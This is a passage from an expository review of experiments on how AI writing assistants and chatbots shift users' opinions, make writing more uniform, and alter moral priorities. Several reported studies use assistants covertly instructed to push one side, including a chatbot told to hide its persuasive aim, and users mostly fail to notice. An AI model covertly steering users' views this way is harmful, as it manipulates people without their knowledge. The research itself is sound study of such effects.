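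In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people write captions for 12 photographs each. Captions averaged 14.6 words without suggestions and 13.9 with them, and those written with suggestions contained about one fewer word that the software would not have predicted. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested and skip "green". This was an early sign of convergence in style. Few people have strong opinions about a photograph of a tennis player, so the result has no bearing on whether suggestions change opinions.

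### An essay on social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested whether biased writing suggestions change people's opinions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 American adults to reply to a mock Reddit discussion with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 people wrote unaided. Another 508 had an assistant that suggested text arguing that social media is good, and 491 had one that suggested text arguing that it is bad.

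The assistant ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT. When a writer paused, the software sent the unfinished text to the model with a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. A suggestion appeared in gray about 1.5 seconds after the pause. The writer could accept it word by word with the Tab key, ask for another or keep typing. In early trials, when writers argued strongly against the intended view, GPT-3 tended to argue their side instead, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86 percent of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view.

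A separate group of 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence of the posts. In the control group, 28 percent of sentences expressed the view that social media is good and 38 percent that it is bad. Either assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would match the assistant's bias, which for the favorable assistant means a rise from 28 percent of sentences to about 44 percent. The effect size for the opinion expressed in the posts was 0.5.

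The effect was larger among people who wrote quickly, possibly because paid participants may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner, but it was still 0.34 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted 11.5 percent whole from the suggestions. About one person in four accepted no suggestions.

Participants then took a survey that did not open with the main question, so that its purpose would be less obvious. In the control group, 35 percent said social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of those who used the favorable assistant. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favorable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Opinions therefore moved less than half as far as the text did, which suggests people wrote some things they did not come to believe.

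An effect of 0.22 is close to the 0.25 by which China's new politics textbooks raised trust in officials. But the Chinese students answered one to four years after high school, whereas these participants answered minutes after writing.

Few participants noticed the slant. Ten percent of those who probably already agreed with their assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 percent of those who probably disagreed. More than half of the second group called the suggestions balanced. About a third of the first group and a fifth of the second thought the assistant had affected their argument. Only 14 percent guessed that the study might be about an assistant's effect on opinions, so a wish to please the researchers probably does not explain the results.

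### Standardized tests, fracking and the death penalty

That experiment covered one topic, chosen partly because few people have entrenched views on it. It did not record participants' opinions beforehand, and it could not separate the effect of writing with an assistant from the effect of reading its arguments. Several of the same researchers addressed all three problems in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March. The paper reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers preregistered both, filing their plans before they collected data.

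In the first experiment, 1,485 participants in three groups each wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group wrote unaided. Another wrote with autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favor standardized tests. The third read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. Afterward, all participants rated their opinion of standardized testing on a five-point scale, among questions on unrelated topics that disguised the study's purpose.

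On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided, a difference of about 12 percent of the scale's range. If answers had a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5 points, which is common on scales like this, the effect size was roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant.

About 30 percent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. This comparison is less secure than the others because people chose whether to accept anything, so those who accepted nothing may have differed from the control group from the start. But in the study of social media essays, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing started further from the assistant's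 position than average, and the comparison understates how far they moved.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took a liberal position on some topics and a conservative one on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from the death penalty task. After a participant typed "In my view," the assistant suggested text saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

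Participants who used the assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its position, while the control group did not. The death penalty is a harder test than social media because most American adults have already heard the arguments. The results also make it unlikely that the earlier finding was limited to one subject or one political direction.

Most users again did not notice the bias or its effect. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others immediately afterward, but neither message reduced the shift. They had expected such messages to protect people, as similar warnings have done against misinformation.

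The researchers in both studies recorded opinions soon after a single writing session, so the experiments cannot show whether the shift would have lasted a week or whether daily use would have made it larger. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their study was probably temporary. Both studies measured attitudes on single issues, not values.

### Why suggestions change opinions

One explanation is that people come to believe what they have written. Psychologists disagree about how this happens. According to cognitive dissonance theory, a conflict between people's words and their opinions makes them uncomfortable, so they adjust the opinions. In self-perception theory, people infer what they think from what they have done, much as an observer would. In a third account, biased scanning, writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and they are still easy to recall when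 people give their opinions in a survey. The lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, told Dolan that the experiments could not distinguish between these accounts.

Evidence from outside AI research slightly favors biased scanning over dissonance and self-perception as an explanation of why writing changes opinions. In *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, the Association for Psychological Science describes a repeat of a classic experiment in which students wrote in favor of higher tuition fees. Their attitudes moved toward what they had written, compared with those of students who wrote about something neutral. But students who could choose whether to write the essay moved no more than those who had to. Dissonance and self-perception both predict a difference, because people told what to write have an excuse for their words and learn little about their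 own views from them. Biased scanning is more consistent with the result because it does not depend on choice.

The weaker effect of the list of arguments also suggests that writing matters. However, the list and the autocomplete differed in other ways too. Participants read the list before they began writing, whereas the autocomplete offered to continue their sentences while they were searching for words. The opinions of participants who accepted no suggestions also changed, which suggests that people were not persuaded only by text they had accepted.

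Biased suggestions may also crowd out a writer's own arguments. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written about social media with a slanted assistant, replaying each session to prompt their memory. Several said that a suggestion had interrupted them before they had worked out what to say. They then considered whether they agreed with it, which took less effort than working out their own view.

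Participants could accept a suggestion simply because they saw nothing wrong with it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. Rejected suggestions could also influence what participants wrote about, since two wrote counterarguments to them. One trained writer resisted by typing too fast for suggestions to appear.

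Bhat and colleagues then analyzed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it on average but finished only 7.5 percent sooner than the control group, in about 250 seconds compared with 269. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds. If the control group had received suggestions when it paused, the suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds. The difference of about 40 seconds is a minimum estimate of the time people spent evaluating suggestions.

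The suggestions also influenced what people wrote about. Those with the favorable assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family, while those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. Both groups covered a narrower range of subjects than people who wrote alone. Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, the difference between the groups is an effect of the assistant, although some of the similarity between suggestions and essays must arise because autocomplete continues whatever the writer has begun. Autocomplete seems to displace a writer's own ideas by filling pauses of a second or two, much as school systems displaced rival teachers by filling children's time.

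The remaining explanation is that users take a suggestion as a sign of what most people, or most informed people, think. There is some evidence that they take it as informed opinion. In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 84 percent of participants whose assistant shared their opinion called it knowledgeable, and only 15 percent of those whose assistant contradicted them said it was not. One person interviewed by Bhat and colleagues began to trust the suggestions because they read as if written by someone who had researched the topic, and eventually accepted them without reading to the end. There is almost no evidence that users take suggestions as a sign of what most people think. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought other people believed. Paluck came closer to measuring this with her questions about norms in Rwanda.

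The findings best fit a combination of crowding out and self-persuasion. Suggestions change which points come to mind, and the writer develops some of them in their own words, then remembers those points when asked for an opinion. This would explain why the suggestions affected even people who accepted none of them, why the list had a weaker effect, and why awareness was low, since most of the text was the writer's own. The last step, from writing to opinion, has the least support. The analysis of sessions traced topics and word counts but not survey answers, so it does not show that the people whose topics changed most also changed their opinions most.

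If crowding out is important, people who write down their own view first should be harder to persuade. Mor Naaman, an author of all three studies, told Science News that he writes down his own view before he uses AI.

### Assistants that nobody has slanted

All of these opinion shifts occurred during single sessions with assistants that researchers had deliberately slanted. They show what a company or government could do with a writing tool, but are weaker evidence about the tools people ordinarily use.

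GPT-3 followed writers who argued strongly for their own view until the researchers added a second instruction to stop it. An ordinary assistant has no hidden instruction to keep favoring one side, so its autocomplete might mostly strengthen what a person already thinks. It would have its greatest effect on people with no clear view, because the first suggestion they see could set the direction. In a population, this could shift opinion among the undecided while leaving committed people where they were, or pushing them further apart.

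Slanted suggestions from an assistant also do not always change what people write. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing, describes earlier findings as mixed. In one experiment it cites, by Baumler and Daumé, people kept writing stories with common stereotypes even when the model suggested words that contradicted them. That model suggested single words, which leave writers more freedom than whole phrases do. In another experiment it cites, a German peer-review exercise, researchers found no significant gender bias in either the suggestions or the students' writing.

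Researchers can directly measure the bias of models that have not been deliberately slanted. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) estimates the average bias that several models introduce on each topic when they improve people's social media posts or draft new ones, and compares it with the opinion each model gives when asked outright. The comparison is useful because a model could decline to take sides in conversation and still bias the posts it edits.

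A slight bias in an assistant's suggestions could affect opinions more in daily life than in an experiment, because people write with the same assistant hundreds of times and others read the results. The effect could also be smaller if users tire of the suggestions or discuss the issue with friends who disagree. Single-session experiments cannot show which is true, but a later eight-week field experiment with chatbots tested repeated exposure.

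### Warnings in conversations

The failure of these warnings may not extend to assistants in general. In two later studies of persuasive conversations, a message of a few sentences cut the effect roughly in half.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment run in July, a week before a European Union rule took effect that requires chatbots to tell users they are AI. Each of 1,500 British adults gave an opinion on one of 60 policy issues, exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for a particular position, and gave their opinion again. The researchers presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign. One group received no further information, and a second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it was to argue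 for and the direction to hide its aim of persuading.

Opinions moved 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the group without a label and 13.1 points in the group with one, but only 6.3 points among people who had read the instructions. The label probably didn't help because it told people nothing new. At least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

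The instructions also made people argue back more and judge the campaign more harshly, but on average their opinions still moved toward the chatbot's position. Disclosure weakened the chatbot's influence without producing a backlash like the one among German Americans after the language bans.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a more general message on 3,208 Americans in two experiments, one on housing policy and one on 15 other political topics. Participants read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and that they may present information selectively. Participants then talked to a model that tried to change their opinion.

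The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 37 to 60 percent). In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the model would take had no clear additional benefit. Trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made people more careful in these conversations without making them distrust AI in general.

The percentage is less certain than the interval suggests. The model nearly always argued against a participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. Some of the change that the warning reportedly halved may therefore not have come from persuasion. In absolute terms, the warning reduced the change by about 2 points out of 100, compared with almost 7 for the disclosed instructions.

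*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. Some first read that its training data favored the party they opposed, and reading this made ChatGPT less persuasive to them.

| Study | What people were doing | What they learned | Effect on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Writing an essay with autocomplete | The suggestions are biased | No reduction, whether told before or after |
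| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Talking to a campaign's chatbot | The chatbot is an AI | No reduction |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Talking to a campaign's chatbot | The chatbot's aim and instructions | About halved |
| Orchinik and Rand | Talking to a persuasive model | Models can be prompted to persuade and may be selective | About halved |

### Why the warnings failed for autocomplete

The size of the original effect does not explain the difference, because nearly half a point on a five-point scale is equivalent to about 12 points out of 100, almost the same as the shift in the British conversations. Timing alone does not explain it either. Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside the suggestions to work, but Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning before the conversation began.

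Chance could partly explain why the second writing experiment found no clear benefit from the warnings. The experiment divided 1,097 people among at least four groups, so it could have missed a small benefit, though it would probably have detected a halving of the shift in users' opinions.

A more serious possibility is that the message failed because of its wording. Dolan describes it as an explicit warning about bias, while Science News likens it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A warning about bias or mistakes doesn't imply that somebody is trying to change the reader's mind. The messages that worked all suggested that somebody might be, or gave people a political reason for distrust.

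The most plausible difference, though, is the task. In a conversation, the other side's arguments arrive as separate messages, and a person who has been warned can answer them. An essay writer has no opponent to answer and instead checks whether each suggestion is true and whether they agree with it. A warning about bias may make them check more carefully, but a one-sided selection of true points still passes that check. One of the interviewed writers denied being influenced, saying that they had rejected some suggestions, but they had no control over which ideas the assistant offered.

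Two other studies of warnings fit this account. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified images of tissue samples, first with help from an AI that made systematic errors and then without it. Participants who were warned about errors picked up less of the AI's bias. Each image had a correct answer that a careful person could find, so extra checking was the right defense.

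In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) warned some of their 149 Indian and American participants about an AI's values by showing them a chart of its answers to 15 questions on topics such as social trust, security and religion. Those who saw the chart took about 20 percent less of their text from the assistant. The study did not test whether their opinions also changed less. Accepting less text may not protect writers much, because suggestions can influence even people who accept none of them.

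None of these experiments gave the same warning to people writing with autocomplete and people talking to a chatbot, so they don't show whether the warning's wording or the task matters more. If the task matters more, parents who dislike an assistant's default values could prepare a child to argue with a chatbot, but would do better to switch autocomplete off until the child has written a first draft.

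## How assistants make writing and ideas more alike, 2023 to 2026

Slanted suggestions can move writers toward one side of an issue, but even unslanted ones can make people's writing more alike, because writers who pause at similar points get similar words. A single essay may be better than its author would have written alone, and researchers can detect the similarity only by comparing many texts by different people.

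### Measuring convergence

Most experiments measure how similar texts are. Software converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers treat two such lists, *a* and *b*, as arrows and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose the software scored essays on only two features, food and family. An essay at (3, 1) is mostly about food and one at (1, 3) is mostly about family, so their similarity is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. If an assistant led the second writer to produce a balanced essay at (2, 2), the similarity would rise to about 0.89. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none has such a simple meaning. Researchers average the score over all pairs of writers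 and check whether it is higher among those who used an assistant.

Another approach measures how much style varies across a population. Researchers score each text on features such as the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. They calculate the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If every score moved halfway toward the mean, the variance would fall to a quarter of its original value.

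Measures of style variation and embedding similarity can give different results, because embeddings mostly capture what a text is about. If one assistant polished a set of recipes and love letters, their style might vary little while their embedding similarity stayed low.

### Better stories that resemble each other

One of the first demonstrations of this effect was *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), which compared essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The average overlap between writers' main points was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only InstructGPT made a significant difference, although both models contributed about the same amount of text. The training that made the model more helpful may therefore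 also have made its users' essays more alike.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write short stories, some with ideas from an AI. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, reports that judges rated stories by writers who could get up to five AI ideas as 8 percent more novel than stories by people working alone. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another. Lee also describes a 2026 meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, which combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small but statistically significant convergence.

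Switching to another company's assistant may not restore much variety, since *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different providers tend to produce similar ideas. How an assistant helps may matter more. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an assistant that asked questions broadened the range of people's ideas. One that made suggestions narrowed the range in a standard creativity test but not when people were inventing products.

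### Indian and American writers

Convergence could move everyone toward a middle point or one group toward another. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States who had each lived in only one country. Participants wrote short texts in English about their favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. In a survey after the writing tasks, the two groups differed significantly on eight of Schwartz's ten values.

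The researchers randomly chose which participants received autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. They did not tell the model to favor any culture, but it started from Western examples. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The suggestions adapted once a participant had typed enough Indian context.

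The table shows how much more similar pairs of essays were when one or both writers had suggestions than when neither did.

| Essays compared | Increase in similarity (effect size) |
|---|---|
| Two Indians, both with suggestions | 0.26 |
| Two Americans, both with suggestions | 0.33 |
| An Indian and an American, both with suggestions | 0.44 |
| An Indian with suggestions and an American without | 0.22 |
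| An Indian without suggestions and an American with them | 0.12 |

With the assistant's suggestions, the average similarity between an Indian and an American essay rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Suggestions brought Indian essays closer to unaided American writing than they brought American essays to unaided Indian writing (last two rows of the table). Both groups probably moved toward the assistant's own style, which was closer to the American one.

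The study's significance tests overstate the certainty of these estimates by treating every pair of essays as a separate observation, even though the 2,784 pairs of unaided Indian and American essays came from only 53 people.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a program to guess each writer's country. It was right for 91 percent of unaided texts and 84 percent of those written with suggestions. On the emails, which didn't mention food or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, accuracy dropped from 83 to 60 percent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 percent of the time. Suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups, so corrected grammar does not explain the change. Part of the change was in vocabulary. Unaided Indian essays had less varied wording than American ones, and suggestions removed the gap, so individual Indian essays became more varied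 while the essays as a group became more alike.

Some cultural detail also disappeared from essays written with suggestions. One participant who wrote unaided about the Hindu festival of Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who had suggestions, wrote of lights, sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". A participant who wrote unaided about biryani, a rice dish, described cooking it in the Malabar style with nutmeg and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. A participant who had suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices".

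Much less evidence shows that people's preferences changed. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions named sushi as a favorite food, compared with none of the 24 without. Christmas was chosen by 14 percent of those with suggestions and 13 percent of those without. Indians with suggestions took about half of their text from the assistant and finished 35 percent faster than those without, so some may have accepted a bland description of Diwali just to save time.

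### Stories, news and research since ChatGPT

Experiments can show that an assistant makes texts more alike, but not whether writing in general has changed. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) investigated both questions in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, using seven datasets with more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

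For the change over time, they used 318,490 stories from the social media site Reddit, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. The texts dated from 2018 to November 2024, except for the news, which ended a year earlier. The researchers scored each text on five measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, which they call writing complexity, and calculated the variance for each month. They then estimated the equation

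variance = α + β₁ × time + β₂ × after launch + β₃ × time since launch + error

where "after launch" is 0 before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and 1 afterward. β₁ is the trend that already existed, β₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the trend from then on.

After the release, variance began to fall, or fell faster, in all three datasets. In the abstracts, where it was already falling, the decline became more than twice as fast. Average complexity rose over the same period, so the writing became more uniform without becoming simpler.

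Sourati and colleagues also report a sharp drop in variance when ChatGPT appeared, and SCIMEX's summary for journalists, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), repeats this. But the immediate drop was significant only in the local news from Patch. That was also the only dataset where the share of texts a detector classified as AI-written did not help predict later variance. Few journalists could have adopted ChatGPT within weeks, so a change at Patch may be a better explanation.

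For the stories and abstracts, past AI use improved predictions of variance beyond what past variance alone could predict. This test is fragile for the stories because the researchers used 20 months of past values for each series, and so had to estimate 41 numbers from 62 months of data. Even a solid result would not rule out that something else drove both trends.

ChatGPT became available to almost everyone at once, so the study has no comparison group like the French villages just below 500 inhabitants, or Michigan and Kentucky during the German ban. Changes in who posts stories on Reddit, or in which topics computer scientists study, could also have reduced variance after 2022. The before-and-after comparison is consistent with an effect of assistants but cannot separate it from these other causes.

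The rewriting experiment provides much better evidence of cause. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT and had three models rephrase or polish them. The study's well-known figure, a 21 to 50 percent fall in the variance of writing complexity, comes from this experiment, not from the trends over time. That is equivalent to a fall of about 11 to 29 percent in the standard deviation. In one case, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of abstracts, the variance rose, though not quite significantly.

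The models largely kept the meaning of the texts they rewrote. On a scale where 1 means identical, 87 percent of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity to their originals. Four of the researchers also compared 20 rewrites with their originals by hand and rated nearly all as having only minor differences.

The effect on a population depends on how many people use assistants. If a quarter of texts went through a model that cut their variance by 40 percent, the overall variance would fall by about 10 percent. It would fall by less if the rewritten texts had a different average from the rest, because the gap between the two groups would add to the spread. Convergence could therefore be hard to see until most people used assistants.

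### Assistants' words in speech

Writers can paste a model's words into a document without making them part of their own vocabulary. People in unscripted conversation have to come up with their own words, so researchers have searched such conversations for signs that assistants affect language even when nobody is using one.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) analyzed 22 million words from conversational podcasts about science and technology. It tracked 20 words that had become much more common in writing since ChatGPT's release, such as "delve" and "intricate". Overall, speakers used these words moderately more often in 2023 to 2025 than before 2022, while their use of synonyms hardly changed. "Surpass" rose from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words, but "crucial" fell by a quarter. The researchers leave open whether AI caused the overall increase.

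Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case for causation in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The paper's latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes that software classified as unscripted. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining the usage trends of other words that ChatGPT neither favored nor avoided and that had followed a similar path before its release. By 13 to 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than estimated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common than estimated, 13 of them clearly so.

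In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent. Only 3 percent of participants had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary. This shows that people can pick up words from an assistant without realizing it, but three minutes is too short to show that the effect lasts.

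Some of the changes in speech did not last. From mid-2024, podcast speakers used "delve" less and less, until its use fell below the level estimated for a world without ChatGPT. By then, people had begun to treat the word as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. The drop below that level resembles a small backlash. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common.

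These increases do not prove convergence. If only heavy users of assistants adopted "meticulous", the difference between them and everyone else would grow.

### From shared style to shared thought

The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025; *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, March 2026) argues that assistants could also make people reason alike. Models learn to predict likely text, so they favor common phrases and ways of framing a problem. Training on human ratings narrows their output further. Millions of people then get similar starting points from a few models, and they often accept a good-enough answer instead of looking for their own.

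The review also raises a concern about the form of reasoning. Models usually present an argument as a series of explicit steps, and users may come to see this as the correct way to think. But people in different cultures reason differently about the same things. Menominee children in the United States, for example, often group animals by habitat or by how they depend on one another, while European American children tend to group them by biological category. If everyone learned to solve problems with the same assistant, such differences might fade. Models trained on the resulting text would then have less variety to learn from.

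The argument is best supported where an assistant supplies ideas as well as wording. Writers in Doshi and Hauser's study produced more similar stories, and people who wrote about social media with a slanted assistant covered a narrower range of subjects. But both findings come from texts written with the assistant's help. The review says that the field lacks long-term studies of reasoning. It cites evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less afterward, but poorer memory does not imply that people think more alike.

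One objection is that people can share a style and still disagree. Judges on the same court write in much the same legal language, yet some of them dissent. The rewriting experiment offers some support. After a model polished speeches from the US Congress, a program was worse at identifying the speaker's party and more often mistook Republicans for Democrats, even though the speakers' politics had not changed and the speeches still said much the same thing. In Facebook posts, people who cared more about moral purity used more religious words, and this link was as strong after rewriting as before. People's writing can therefore become more alike, and even sound more like one political side, without any change in their values. Later experiments with conversations suggest that values can also shift without converging.

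Another objection is that common standards for writing are much older than AI. Anderson and colleagues note that printing helped to standardize written language centuries ago, yet people went on disagreeing in print. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani accept that global communication was reducing variety in language and thought before assistants appeared. But unlike a printing press, an assistant can supply the argument itself. The precedent is reassuring about people who use an assistant to polish a finished draft, but less so about people who ask it what to write. To find out whether the second group comes to think more alike, researchers would have to assign people to use an assistant for months, then compare their unaided ideas with those of a control group.

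The history of national languages also suggests caution about inferring that people think more alike because they write more alike. French schools spread a national standard, but schools in Catalonia spread Catalan without reliably spreading a Catalan identity. Schools that taught a standard language also taught history, religion or civics, so even where loyalties did change, the language alone may not have been responsible. Assistants also combine form and content, but the same assistant can be used in many countries. A national language made regions within a country more alike and could leave the differences between countries intact. In Agarwal's experiment, the same assistant made Indian and American writing more alike, and similarity increased more between the two countries than within either one.

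## Conversations with assistants and changes in values, 2024 to 2026

People can pick up an assistant's phrases without changing what they care about. To find out whether assistants change priorities too, researchers have measured people's values and moral judgments before and after conversations, and in a few cases again weeks later. They already had good evidence that a model can change people's opinions on political issues when someone instructs it to.

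In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with a persuasive model changed people's views on British political issues 41 to 52 percent more than a written message did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with laypeople, canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters moved people's views 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and the models moved them 4.6 points further. Most of this lead seems to come from how much the models wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they only tied with debaters who had practiced against AI. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at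 raising real donations for Save the Children.

All these models had instructions to persuade, and nearly all the conversations concerned attitudes to a single policy or cause.

### Ordinary assistants and personal priorities

Rahman and colleagues came closest to testing everyday use. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three dilemmas from Reddit posts, each of which set someone's own interests against their ties to other people. In one, a person has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wants to live. In another, a 23-year-old who provides most of the care for a younger sibling has signed a lease two hours away. After writing each piece of advice, participants answered a different third of the 57 statements in Schwartz's values questionnaire.

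Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. Before writing about the second, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 per model. The researchers told the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or advocate any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed text that combined the same three models' summaries of the dilemma and added no new considerations.

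The main outcome was the balance between personal focus (openness to change and self-enhancement) and social focus (conservation and self-transcendence):

score = average of personal-focus items − average of social-focus items

All four groups started slightly on the social side. After the conversation, the three groups with an assistant had moved to the personal side. Compared with the control group, the shift on the six-point scale was 0.43 points with ChatGPT (effect size 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (0.37). An effect size of 0.51 takes an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 70th.

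Self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, accounted for most of the shift. Self-transcendence fell relative to the other values, mainly because participants rated those values higher. They did not report caring much less about other people.

The shift did not last through the third dilemma, which took participants about six minutes. By the end of it, none of the three groups differed significantly from the control group. Their scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, but part of the gap closed because the control group's scores had risen by 0.11. Giving advice on one dilemma after another may itself nudge people toward personal focus.

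This pattern fits a change in which priorities people had in mind, with no sign that their underlying values changed. The cause is less clear, because the assistants could raise considerations that the fixed text left out, but the conversations also took almost four minutes longer than the reading. People's opinions of their assistant did not predict how much they changed, so trust or liking probably wasn't the reason. The three models shifted people in nearly the same direction, which suggests that changing providers would make little difference, although groups of 50 are too small to rule out a modest difference.

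### A shift without convergence

Rahman and colleagues also tested for convergence by treating each person's value scores as an arrow. The arrow's direction shows which values the person puts above others, and its length shows how widely their scores are spread. Suppose one person scores achievement 1 point above their own average and tradition 1 point below, while another scores them 0.2 above and 0.2 below. Their arrows point in the same direction, but the first is five times as long.

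The researchers found no convergence in the direction of participants' arrows, which represents which values they ranked first. Immediately after the conversations, directions had become slightly more varied among people who had used an assistant than in the control group. By the third dilemma, however, assistant users had become more similar in the length of their arrows, which represents how strongly they ranked their values. Relative to the control group, the spread in length had shrunk by 39 percent of its original value.

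The result on length is hard to interpret because it appeared only after the shift had disappeared, and because the control group's profiles became more spread out over the same period. On direction, the study could reliably detect only a narrowing of about 23 degrees or more around Schwartz's circle, so its result does not rule out a smaller convergence.

The participants' advice didn't converge either. Each person's advice resembled the messages they had received from the assistant more than the messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. People took different things from their conversations, even though the average moved in one direction.

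### Moral judgments two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment, which found that a persuasive chatbot had lasting effects on people's moral judgments. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each scenario, they spoke for five minutes to a chatbot that replied in text, then rated the scenario again. The chatbot tried to change their judgment of four scenarios, and for the other four it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all eight scenarios again about two weeks later.

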